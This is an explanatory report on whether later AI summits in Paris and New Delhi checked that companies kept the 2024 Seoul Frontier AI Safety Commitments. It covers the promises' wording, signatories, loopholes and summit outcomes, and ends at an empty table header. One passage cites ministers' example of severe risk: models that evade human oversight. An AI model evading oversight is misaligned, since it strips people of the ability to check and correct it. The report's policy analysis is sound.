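# Did later AI summits check whether developers kept the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments?

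## What did AI developers promise at Seoul, and who was meant to check?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Sixteen developers agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted together. Four more companies joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks from its most capable models and keep those risks within limits. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

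Seoul was the second summit in a series. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the safe development of AI. France hosted the third, in Paris, and India the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026; the next is due in Geneva in 2027. The series has no permanent organisation. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host. The subjects have changed with the hosts. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, the meetings up to Paris dealt with frontier risks, safety research and AI in the public interest, while India gave priority to the needs of countries outside the West. Any check at the Paris summit on promises due by then therefore depended on what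 the French organisers chose to put on the programme.

### The text of the Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the official document, is about a thousand words long. Signatories promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", the only deadline in the text. The document defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

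Some signatories already had such a document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first voluntary policies to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025, all of them signatories. Signatories that already had a policy needed to do little new work to meet the Seoul deadline, but the rest had to write one in under nine months.

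Alongside the framework, signatories affirm a list of existing good practices, none with a deadline. They agree to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, from theft. The list also includes rewarding outsiders who report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and reporting publicly what a model can and cannot do.

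Eight numbered paragraphs then describe the approach under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V cover Outcome 1, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Under paragraph I, signatories assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release, and consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

In Paragraph II, signatories promise to set thresholds in advance, at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company reduces it. They also promise to monitor how close a model has come to a threshold, explain how they decided on the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They may base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone could assess whether the model has crossed it.

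In paragraph III, companies promise to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security for its weights. In paragraph IV, they promise to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard can achieve that, they will not develop or deploy the model. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes this promise in its opening summary. It is a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds under paragraph II and judges under paragraph IV whether its model has crossed them. Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in this work.

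Outcome 2, on accountability, consists only of paragraph VI, in which signatories commit to follow paragraphs I to V and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do so. This accountability is internal, since the paragraph concerns a company's own governance.

Outcome 3 is transparency to outsiders. In paragraph VII signatories promise to tell the public how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the safety framework, and the company's adherence to it. This is the closest the document comes to outside review, but it only requires an explanation, so a company that wrote "no outside body assesses our framework" would have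 fulfilled paragraph VIII.

### The signatories

The UK government added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, the only update shown on its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The table sorts all twenty organisations by home country, following Jackson's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) for the first sixteen.

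| Home country | Agreed on 21 May 2024 | Listed on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The four late signatories appeared on the list three days before the Paris summit opened. The government's update note sets no separate deadline for them, so on a literal reading they had three days to publish a framework. It seems more likely that nobody had considered their deadline. MLex asked the British technology ministry for comment and got no reply.

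### Gaps and escape clauses

The document names no reviewer. The closest candidates are the "trusted actors", including home governments or a body that a government appoints, with whom companies should share details too sensitive for the public. These actors have no duty to judge this information or report what they find. The document defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for eleven of the twenty signatories. Britain had the most visible stake in the promise because it announced the commitments and keeps the list of signatories. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind is in London, but no signatory has its headquarters in Britain, so the British government had no special claim to see the sensitive details.

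The commitments also have no reporting form. Companies could publish a framework of any length, in any order, under any title, which makes the frameworks laborious to compare. The omission stands out because a different voluntary code, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, did get a tool for developers to report on their safety work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development launched that tool on the same day that the four late signatories appeared, according to MLex. Several Seoul signatories had agreed to use it.

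The document sets a deadline for publication but not for review, and nothing in it falls due after Paris. It also sets no consequences for breaking a promise, and has no procedure for warning a company that misses the deadline or removing it from the list.

The document gives companies a good deal of discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, leaving each company to decide whether it should assess risk before and during training, consider the results of internal and external evaluations, give governments a say in the thresholds, and share confidential detail with them.

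The commercial exception in paragraph VII works in a similar way. A company may withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do harm "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself judges whether it would. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this limit on the day of the announcement, and added that companies would still have to give fuller details to trusted actors.

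A third opening is the provision that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. A company whose model is nearing a threshold could move the threshold, explain why in public, and still comply with the letter of the Seoul commitments. There is a fair case for the flexibility, because nobody in 2024 knew how best to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a framework frozen that year would have become outdated. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of technology and society at the University of Toronto, praised this flexibility in the UK government's press release, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops.

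The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company whose products trail the leaders could argue that it has none. The document has no rule on who decides whether a model counts as frontier.

### What ministers and critics expected

The governments that met in Seoul did not fill these gaps in their own agreements. In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union only "note" the companies' promises. The same paragraph is more supportive of the Hiroshima code, which the leaders undertake to help put into operation. The next day's ministerial statement, from 27 countries and the European Union, does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

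Ministers recognised that governments had a growing role in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models. They also planned to work with companies and academics to define the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Their examples of severe risk were models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Shared thresholds would have given a reviewer an independent standard for judging the thresholds that companies set themselves. But the ministers did not assign any institution to apply that standard. They asked the AI safety institutes, the new government bodies that test advanced models, to share methods and work on testing guidelines.

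British ministers nonetheless spoke as if the commitments made companies accountable. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the press release that they ensured "transparency and accountability" from the leading companies. Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". Neither explained how anyone would find out if a company released a model that crossed its threshold.

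Judging by statements from the period, ministers probably expected publication itself to serve as the check. After Bletchley, the government had said in an answer on the UK Parliament website that the safety policies of seven leading companies would "enable public scrutiny". Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the signatory Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing his company's framework alongside others in France. His remark shows that at least one signatory expected the subject to come up in Paris, although a discussion among companies falls short of an examination.

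Two days after the announcement, Chris Bryant, speaking for the opposition in the House of Commons, asked whether the companies were "still marking their own homework". He also asked whether they had kept the promises they made at the Bletchley summit six months earlier, particularly the promise to let the British AI Safety Institute test models before release. Saqib Bhatti, the junior minister replying, agreed that the agreements were voluntary and said the government would legislate "when the time is right". The record in the UK Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains no answer from him on whether companies had kept the Bletchley promises. Donelan had taken the same position on legislation in an interview in LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024), adding that the summits were a way for governments to get a grip on the risks before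 legislating.

Bryant had reason to ask about Bletchley, because Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers that promised pre-release access had not yet provided it. When Computer Weekly raised this with the technology ministry and asked when mandatory rules would come, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Critics outside government focused on enforcement. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he had seen no "mention of consequences". Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulation with "teeth" and institutions able to set limits on behalf of the people affected. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, her colleague Matt Davies pointed out that drug companies must satisfy a regulator that can keep a product off the market, and that this power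 shapes the rules from the start. Under a voluntary scheme, he said, "companies have all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away". He feared that if governments added accountability only later, they would inherit rules that industry had largely written.

Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop was unimpressed by the promises and cited OpenAI, which had just disbanded its team on long-term risks. But he trusted politicians no more, and preferred that company leaders state publicly and explicitly what they would do. Several supporters saw the commitments as a step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, called them a foundation for domestic rules. The dispute was mostly about how long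 voluntary promises could stand alone, since hardly anyone claimed that the commitments came with a means of enforcement.

### Three kinds of check

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time, described the commitments as about as good as could be hoped for, short of every company adopting a specific policy. But it complained that people discussed only which companies had a plan, and paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them.

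That complaint shows the difference between three checks that are easy to confuse. A publication check establishes whether a safety framework exists and anyone can read it. An adequacy check judges whether the framework includes what the company promised, and whether following it would control the risk. A framework could cover every paragraph of the Seoul commitments and still fail to control the risk because its thresholds are far too high. An adherence check establishes whether the company follows its framework.

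Each check requires much more evidence than the one before. A reviewer can check publication by finding the document online and looking at its date. Checking adequacy takes expertise and an agreed standard, but the material is public. Checking adherence takes internal information about which tests staff ran and when, what the results were, and who approved the release. Much of that is the kind of information paragraph VII allows companies to withhold.

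If a hypothetical company, Fernhill, put a twelve-page safety framework on its website a week before the Paris summit, it would immediately pass the publication check.

Fernhill does less well on the adequacy check, where a reasonable grader would give it half a pass. Its framework covers two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model crosses the threshold for biological weapons if it enables a person with undergraduate training to produce a known pathogen that the person could not produce with a search engine and a textbook. The framework includes the reasons for that choice, an example, a list of safeguards and a rule that a safety committee blocks release if the safeguards fail in testing. On cyberattacks, it has only a one-sentence promise to monitor the risk and take suitable measures. That sentence sets no threshold, so there is no point at which paragraph IV would oblige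 the company to stop.

Four months later Fernhill releases a new model. In the model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, the company states that staff tested the model under the framework and found it below the biological threshold. The card includes no scores or dates and doesn't mention whether the committee met. The company may have done everything it promised, or it may have run the tests after release, run them badly or skipped them. An outsider cannot tell, so the right verdict on adherence is "unknown", which is neither a pass nor a fail. A headline that Fernhill had "met its Seoul commitments" would be based only on the publication check.

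Any of the three checks could form part of a formal review, in which a summit, or a body mandated by one, publishes findings on which signatories kept their promises and which did not. A tracker, a public list in which an outside organisation records who has published a framework, provides findings but has no summit mandate. A summit session where companies present their frameworks is not a formal review either, because it produces no such findings. The same is true of a communiqué that welcomes progress in general terms.

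Private contact between governments and companies does not qualify either. In July 2025 a British MP asked what the government was doing to help ensure that signatories honoured their Seoul promises. The minister Feryal Clark replied, in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government expected them to keep their agreements, and that its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) was in continuing discussions with all major developers about their frameworks. Those discussions may amount to a check of adherence, but Clark's answer contained no finding about any company.

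An annex to the Paris summit's statement listing the twenty companies and whether each had published a framework would have counted as a formal review. This would not have required inspectors or access to confidential information.

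## Did the Paris summit check whether companies had kept the promise?

The Paris summit produced no formal review. The closest any government came to examining the safety frameworks before the deadline was probably a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024, eleven weeks before the summit. The British AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI organised it for about 100 invited guests from the signatories and research organisations.

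### The November conference

In September 2024, most signatories had no framework to examine. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published one and another thirteen that had promised one at Seoul.

The organisers planned the conference as a workshop for companies that were still writing their safety frameworks. Their call for submissions, reproduced in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, follows the Seoul commitments almost paragraph by paragraph. Under paragraph I, they asked how current tests of a model might miss a risk. Under paragraph II, they asked how companies define thresholds, who should set them, and how anyone could assess whether a threshold is adequate. For paragraphs III and IV, they asked for papers on safeguards around a model's release and on the cost and effectiveness of protecting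 weights from theft. For paragraph VI, they asked about internal governance and what companies could learn from other industries. For paragraphs VII and VIII, they asked what companies should tell the public, what they should tell only governments, and how an industry of outside auditors might develop.

The organisers treated these questions as open research problems about frameworks in general, although a reviewer would need answers to most of them. Nobody had to defend a particular framework. Signatories could bring a current or draft framework, or part of one, "to solicit feedback and discussion". The organisers also asked what companies without a framework found difficult and what resources would help them, which is more suited to helping companies write a framework than to checking whether they had kept the promise.

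The November event could not determine whether companies had published their frameworks on time, because the deadline was in February. In *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, the UK government said that developers would set out details of their frameworks, and described the event as a chance for them to "take stock and share ideas". It did not say that the event would judge whether they had kept their commitments. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the talks would show companies where they could strengthen their plans.

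A month before Paris, the co-host used a stronger term for the conference in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues), calling it an "additional checkpoint" at which companies had given detailed updates on their frameworks. If so, the British institute probably knew by the end of November which of the companies present were on course and which were struggling. That information would also have been useful to the public, but it was not made public.

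Published proceedings would have changed that. In the call for submissions, the institute said it intended to publish lightly edited proceedings that included most of the submissions. Its staff edited the page after 14 February 2025 to note the institute's change of name, but the page still describes the proceedings as a plan and doesn't link to them. The proceedings probably never appeared, though some contributors may have published their papers separately.

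### A guide to writing frameworks

The institute did publish a paper on the subject just before the summit. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises in 38 pages what companies, governments and researchers then thought about how to write an effective framework. It divides a framework into three parts (identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance) and describes emerging practices for each. The institute lists the paper among its research, which makes it the closest thing to an official British view of what a framework should contain.

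The paper could help with an adequacy check, but it is presented as an overview and a starting point for discussion, and its abstract names no company. It also came out on 5 February, five days before the summit, too late to help a company that had not yet started.

The institute later discussed the paper in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a blog post about safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). In it, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe the paper as an overview for developers and say that "over 11 frameworks" had come out, but they do not say which companies' frameworks these were. A reader who knew that twenty companies had made the promise could work out that some frameworks were probably missing, but not which ones.

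The Paris summit did not include a review, although methods for one already existed. Five months earlier, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* had offered criteria for judging frameworks. It also mentions a rapid review, done before the 2023 Bletchley summit, that compared companies' statements about their safety policies with 42 practices proposed by the British technology ministry. With some work, reviewers could have made a similar comparison in Paris.

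### What the French organisers planned

The French organisers wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that the summit would be an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by the major developers. The sentence appears under "Trusted AI", one of five work tracks, and Guillaume Poupard led that track for the French president. In the quoted sentence, the organisers did not mention the safety frameworks or the deadline, or say who would take stock or how.

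The working group on trusted AI could have checked whether companies had kept the Seoul commitments. According to the organisers, it included more than twenty states, the European Commission, about fifty civil society organisations and around thirty companies. The organisers announced results from the group on cybersecurity, the malicious use of AI and the manipulation of information, but none on the commitments.

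The outline programme in the press kit has no slot for companies to report on their commitments either. A week of events began on 6 February with a scientific conference, followed by a weekend on culture. The summit proper opened at the Grand Palais on 10 February with a forum of talks, round tables and presentations, "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence". Heads of state and government met there the next day, while companies and investors held a business day at Station F, a start-up campus. The programme did include one practical security exercise, in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts were to work through crises involving AI systems.

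In their section on global governance, the organisers also came close to describing the problem with the Seoul commitments. They wrote that accountability for AI companies was very strict in the commitments demanded of them but very loose in practice, because of a "lack of competent control institutions". They proposed surveying the existing initiatives and seeking a consensus on how to coordinate them. Checking whether companies had kept the Seoul commitments was already due and would have been a smaller task.

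President Emmanuel Macron closed the first day with a speech about investment (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He announced €109 billion of private money for France, promised simpler rules, and said that data centres would get the same fast treatment as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. He left "smart regulation" and the public interest to the next day's talks among leaders. He did not mention Seoul or the safety frameworks, although the deadline for them had just arrived.

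### The leaders' statement

The statement from those talks has six numbered paragraphs. In the fifth, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and write that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", before turning to information integrity and transparency. This wording comes from the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The French text, on the Gendarmerie nationale website, uses the same verb, "nous notons".

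The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 had also "noted" the companies' promise, but it was only hours old and there was little else they could do. By February 2025 it had fallen due, and the leaders in Paris could have reported how many companies had kept it. They named no company and did not mention a framework or the deadline, which falls well short of a formal review.

The leaders also did not ask anyone to check later. The last paragraph of their statement lists events at which they would follow up on their own commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a forum on ethics in Thailand. It does not list the next summit in the series, in India.

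Elsewhere in the statement, the same governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. A similar body to monitor safety promises would have fitted easily into the text.

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. They include the home countries of all the companies that made the Seoul promise, except the United States, which did not sign.

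### The panel on voluntary commitments

One session in Paris dealt with the Seoul commitments. In a one-hour panel on the morning of 10 February, speakers discussed the progress of the commitments and of the G7's Hiroshima process, how the two relate, and how hard it is to turn such early steps into real accountability. This account comes from *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), published by interface, a think tank that had a speaker on the panel.

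Audrey Plonk of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development moderated. The speakers were Takuo Imagawa, a Japanese vice-minister; Sara Hooker, vice-president of research at Cohere; John McDermid, a professor of computer science at the University of York; Peter Sarlin, chief executive of AMD Silo AI; and Lisa Soder, a researcher at interface. Only Hooker worked for a signatory. Neither the British nor the South Korean government had a speaker.

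The panel was almost certainly part of the official programme, since it took place on the day of the official forum and interface refers readers to the programme on the French presidency's website for the full schedule. It may even have been the stocktaking that the press kit had announced. But interface reports no finding from it about any company or about the signatories as a group. An hour was hardly long enough to reach one, since twenty signatories would have had three minutes each even if the panel had spent no time on the Hiroshima process.

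The panel seems to contradict a well-known complaint about the summit. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that the programme "excluded follow-up from companies" that had promised frameworks. Two other accounts help reconcile the complaint with the panel. In *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli reported that many signatories had complied, but that none presented its framework at the event and they used the stage to show new products instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that presentations on company frameworks took place offsite, in hotels around Paris, and that the participating organisations had arranged them in a hurry.

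The official programme included a general discussion of the commitments, but presentations on the frameworks themselves took place elsewhere. Campos and Touzet are right only if "follow-up" means requiring companies to report on what they had done, rather than any discussion of the subject. Hooker, a Cohere executive, may have described her company's work during the panel, but that would not amount to a review of twenty companies.

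Anyone who wanted to know whether companies had kept the promise had to look outside the summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, described the Seoul deadline and cited a tracker that a civil society group had released afterwards.

### What OpenAI said about its own compliance

Companies could still report on themselves, and OpenAI (2025) did so in a post on 7 February, three days before the summit. It said it had published its Preparedness Framework after the Bletchley summit. The framework covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the autonomy of models, with risk levels from low to critical. OpenAI had therefore published a safety framework before it promised one at Seoul, and it would have passed a check on whether companies had published one.

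The post is less helpful for judging whether the framework was adequate. OpenAI wrote that it was revising the framework, including its thresholds and safeguards, and would publish the new version later in 2025. The Seoul commitments encourage revision, but this meant that a reviewer in Paris would have been judging a document OpenAI planned to replace. The company did not go through the eight paragraphs of the commitments and explain how the framework met each one, although it linked to a longer report on its voluntary commitments.

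OpenAI offered some evidence that it had kept the commitments. It had published system cards, its name for model cards, for five products since Seoul (4o, o1, Sora, Operator and o3-mini), and the British and American AI safety institutes had tested two of its models, o1-preview and o1. This is stronger evidence than a general assurance, because outsiders can read the cards and government staff ran some of the tests. OpenAI did not say in the post what the institutes found, or whether their results affected any decision to release a model. It also said that it would publish a system card for deep research, its research tool, before it expanded access, which suggests that some customers were already using the tool without one. The Seoul commitments set no date for such reports, so this broke no explicit promise, but an examiner would have wanted to ask about it.

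In the post, OpenAI also mistakenly called itself a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed. The companies made separate promises at Bletchley. The mistake is harmless, but nobody at the summit was responsible for correcting it or for testing the more important claims.

Self-reporting did not trouble everyone. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford was otherwise critical of the summit but welcomed the new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as evidence that voluntary commitments were still working. He was welcoming their publication, and he referred readers to a summary by METR for the state of the frameworks. He also asked where Mistral, the only French signatory, was.

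### The French agenda and its critics

France gave the commitments little room because it had other priorities for the summit. The organisers thought too few countries had a say in AI. They wrote in the AI Action Summit's press kit that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. The French presidency told Maddyness that it did not want "just a conversation between the US and China" (*Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit*, 2025). That is why India co-chaired the summit and nearly 100 countries received invitations. According to The Star's *Government chiefs and tech leaders gather in Paris for AI summit* (2025), the stated aims included mapping how the world governs AI, making the technology more ethical, accessible and frugal, and strengthening European sovereignty over it.

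The organisers also worried about problems that the Seoul commitments do not cover. They expected the AI industry to need ten times more energy in 2026 than in 2023, which they called unsustainable, and they thought a few private companies had too much market power. They still included safety, as a condition for public trust. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*, the foreign ministry's page, lists trust in AI as one of five themes, alongside public service, work, innovation and culture, and global governance. To the organisers, a promise by twenty companies about severe risks was a modest part of a much larger subject.

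Critics thought France had largely dropped safety from the summit. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that Paris was supposed to build on the promises from Seoul and "ignored them entirely". It also reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and that the organisers had pushed the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence, into a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussion of risk had been "excised". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which had signed the commitments, called the summit a missed opportunity.

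Some of this is exaggerated. When the draft statement leaked, the blogger thezvi complained in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that it didn't mention even previous commitments. But the final statement does note the commitments, and Transformer, which had obtained the draft, says the two texts were identical. The commitments also came up in a panel and in a line of the press kit, so the official programme did not "ignore entirely" what companies had promised. The summit did almost nothing, though, to find out whether they had kept that promise.

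The wider agenda does not fully explain this. CSIS points out that agreement was much harder to reach among more than 100 countries than among the 30 at Bletchley, which is a good reason for a weak joint statement. But the French hosts could have published a list of available frameworks without anyone else's agreement. They might have found the entry for Mistral awkward, given Wildeford's question. In his speech, Macron had praised Mistral's new agreement with the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën, and according to Transformer the summit promoted the company constantly. However, no source shows that this affected the organisers' decisions, and they may not have thought of making a list.

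The Paris summit did not adopt a modest plan that Dennis and colleagues had proposed in January. They wanted the summits to become the main international forum for tracking the commitments, with companies updating the other participants on their frameworks, so that regular public scrutiny would hold them to their promises. They also advised governments to prioritize securing existing promises over asking for stronger ones, because too many demands could drive participants away.

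After the summit, the critics disagreed about whether the series was still the right place for such work. Campos and Touzet relayed a proposal to split future summits into two tracks, with one reserved for the most advanced models. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back to the aims of Bletchley, and preferred separate talks on safety and security. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

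### Why Britain did not sign

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. This explanation does not support reading the refusal as a protest at how France had treated the Seoul commitments, in which Britain had played a part.

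Twycross (2025), a minister who had taken a question on the subject in the House of Lords, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a July 2025 letter to Lord Effingham. She added that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Her letter does not mention the Seoul commitments.

Campos and Touzet read the refusal more generously. They wrote that, together with Britain's continued spending on its AI Security Institute, it could show a willingness to defend what Bletchley had begun. That is possible, since severe risks from AI are partly a matter of national security, and a government concerned about them had reason to find the statement weak. But Britain did not need France's permission to check whether companies had kept the promise. Its institute had heard from the companies in November and was tracking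 published frameworks closely enough to count them.

The United States had different reasons for not signing the statement. CSIS reports that the American government disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment. According to a report in *The Times* cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the government had also demanded that the text leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it mentions the other two. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The home government of most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments was therefore unlikely to press for a review of them.

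## Did the New Delhi summit check?

The New Delhi summit did not produce a formal review either. India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, a year after the Seoul deadline. Governments endorsed a declaration and companies made new promises, but neither reported on the Seoul commitments. Before the summit opened, Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* reported that hardly anyone expected tangible progress on governance.

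### What the declaration contains

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under each theme, governments "take note of" or "recognize" one or more voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy.

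The declaration does not mention the safety frameworks. It comes closest to the Seoul commitments under "Secure and Trusted AI", where the governments "recognize the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. The phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" covers safety frameworks, but it also covers almost anything else a company chooses to do about security.

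The same passage introduces a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A reviewer might use some of those tools, but the library has no role in examining companies.

The New Delhi Declaration does not mention Seoul, any earlier summit, frontier models or a stocktake, whereas the leaders in Paris had at least noted the companies' earlier commitments. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety" or "risk". Some press summaries made it sound more demanding than it is. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but neither "ethical" nor "transparency" appears in the text.

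The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council's secretariat circulated on 10 February, nine days before the date the summit gives for the declaration. Like the final declaration, the draft does not mention Seoul, and its paragraph on security is identical to the final one. Negotiators therefore did not remove a reference to Seoul in the last days of negotiation. An earlier version may have mentioned Seoul, but there is no evidence that it did.

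The omission is more striking because the endorsers include the home countries of all twenty Seoul signatories and both Seoul hosts, Britain and South Korea. A copy of the list on an Indian embassy's website has 89 names: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The list later grew to more than 90, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

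The United States also endorsed the declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls noteworthy because the country had stayed out of the Paris statement. Its delegation still opposed international oversight. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). The United States probably would not have endorsed a declaration with a paragraph reviewing the conduct of mostly American companies. This may help explain the text's mild wording, although the draft shows only that the wording was in place before the delegates arrived.

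### The new promises by companies

On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, often called the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. The 15-minute session ended with company leaders joining Prime Minister Narendra Modi on stage. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw introduces two commitments but then counts four, the last three of which are versions of the same promise about languages. Other accounts agree that there are two.

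Under the first commitment, companies will publish statistics on how people use their AI systems, using anonymised data combined across many users so that the results do not identify anyone. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*, adds that companies may release the figures themselves or through international collaborations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian technology ministry as saying that the purpose is to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". For example, a labour ministry could use the figures to see which occupations are adopting AI fastest and plan its training courses accordingly.

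Under the second commitment, companies will work together to test their systems in languages and cultural settings that existing tests neglect, especially in poorer countries. Translating existing tests is not enough. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test translated from English into an Indian language may contain none of the questions that Indian patients would ask about the disease.

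The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists eleven participants. Seven are Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are Indian developers, which IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* identifies as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The list may be missing one, since Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage. Even so, most Seoul signatories appear not to have joined. Mistral is not on the list, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote at the summit.

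Perrigo found "no overt mention" in the new commitments of the earlier summits' work on AI risks. According to The Asia Group, companies should publish their usage statistics under these commitments "by the next AI Summit", the same kind of deadline the Seoul signatories accepted for their frameworks. Vaishnaw did not mention this deadline in his announcement. The Asia Group gives no date for the work on languages, so no company could be said to have missed a deadline for it.

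| | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|
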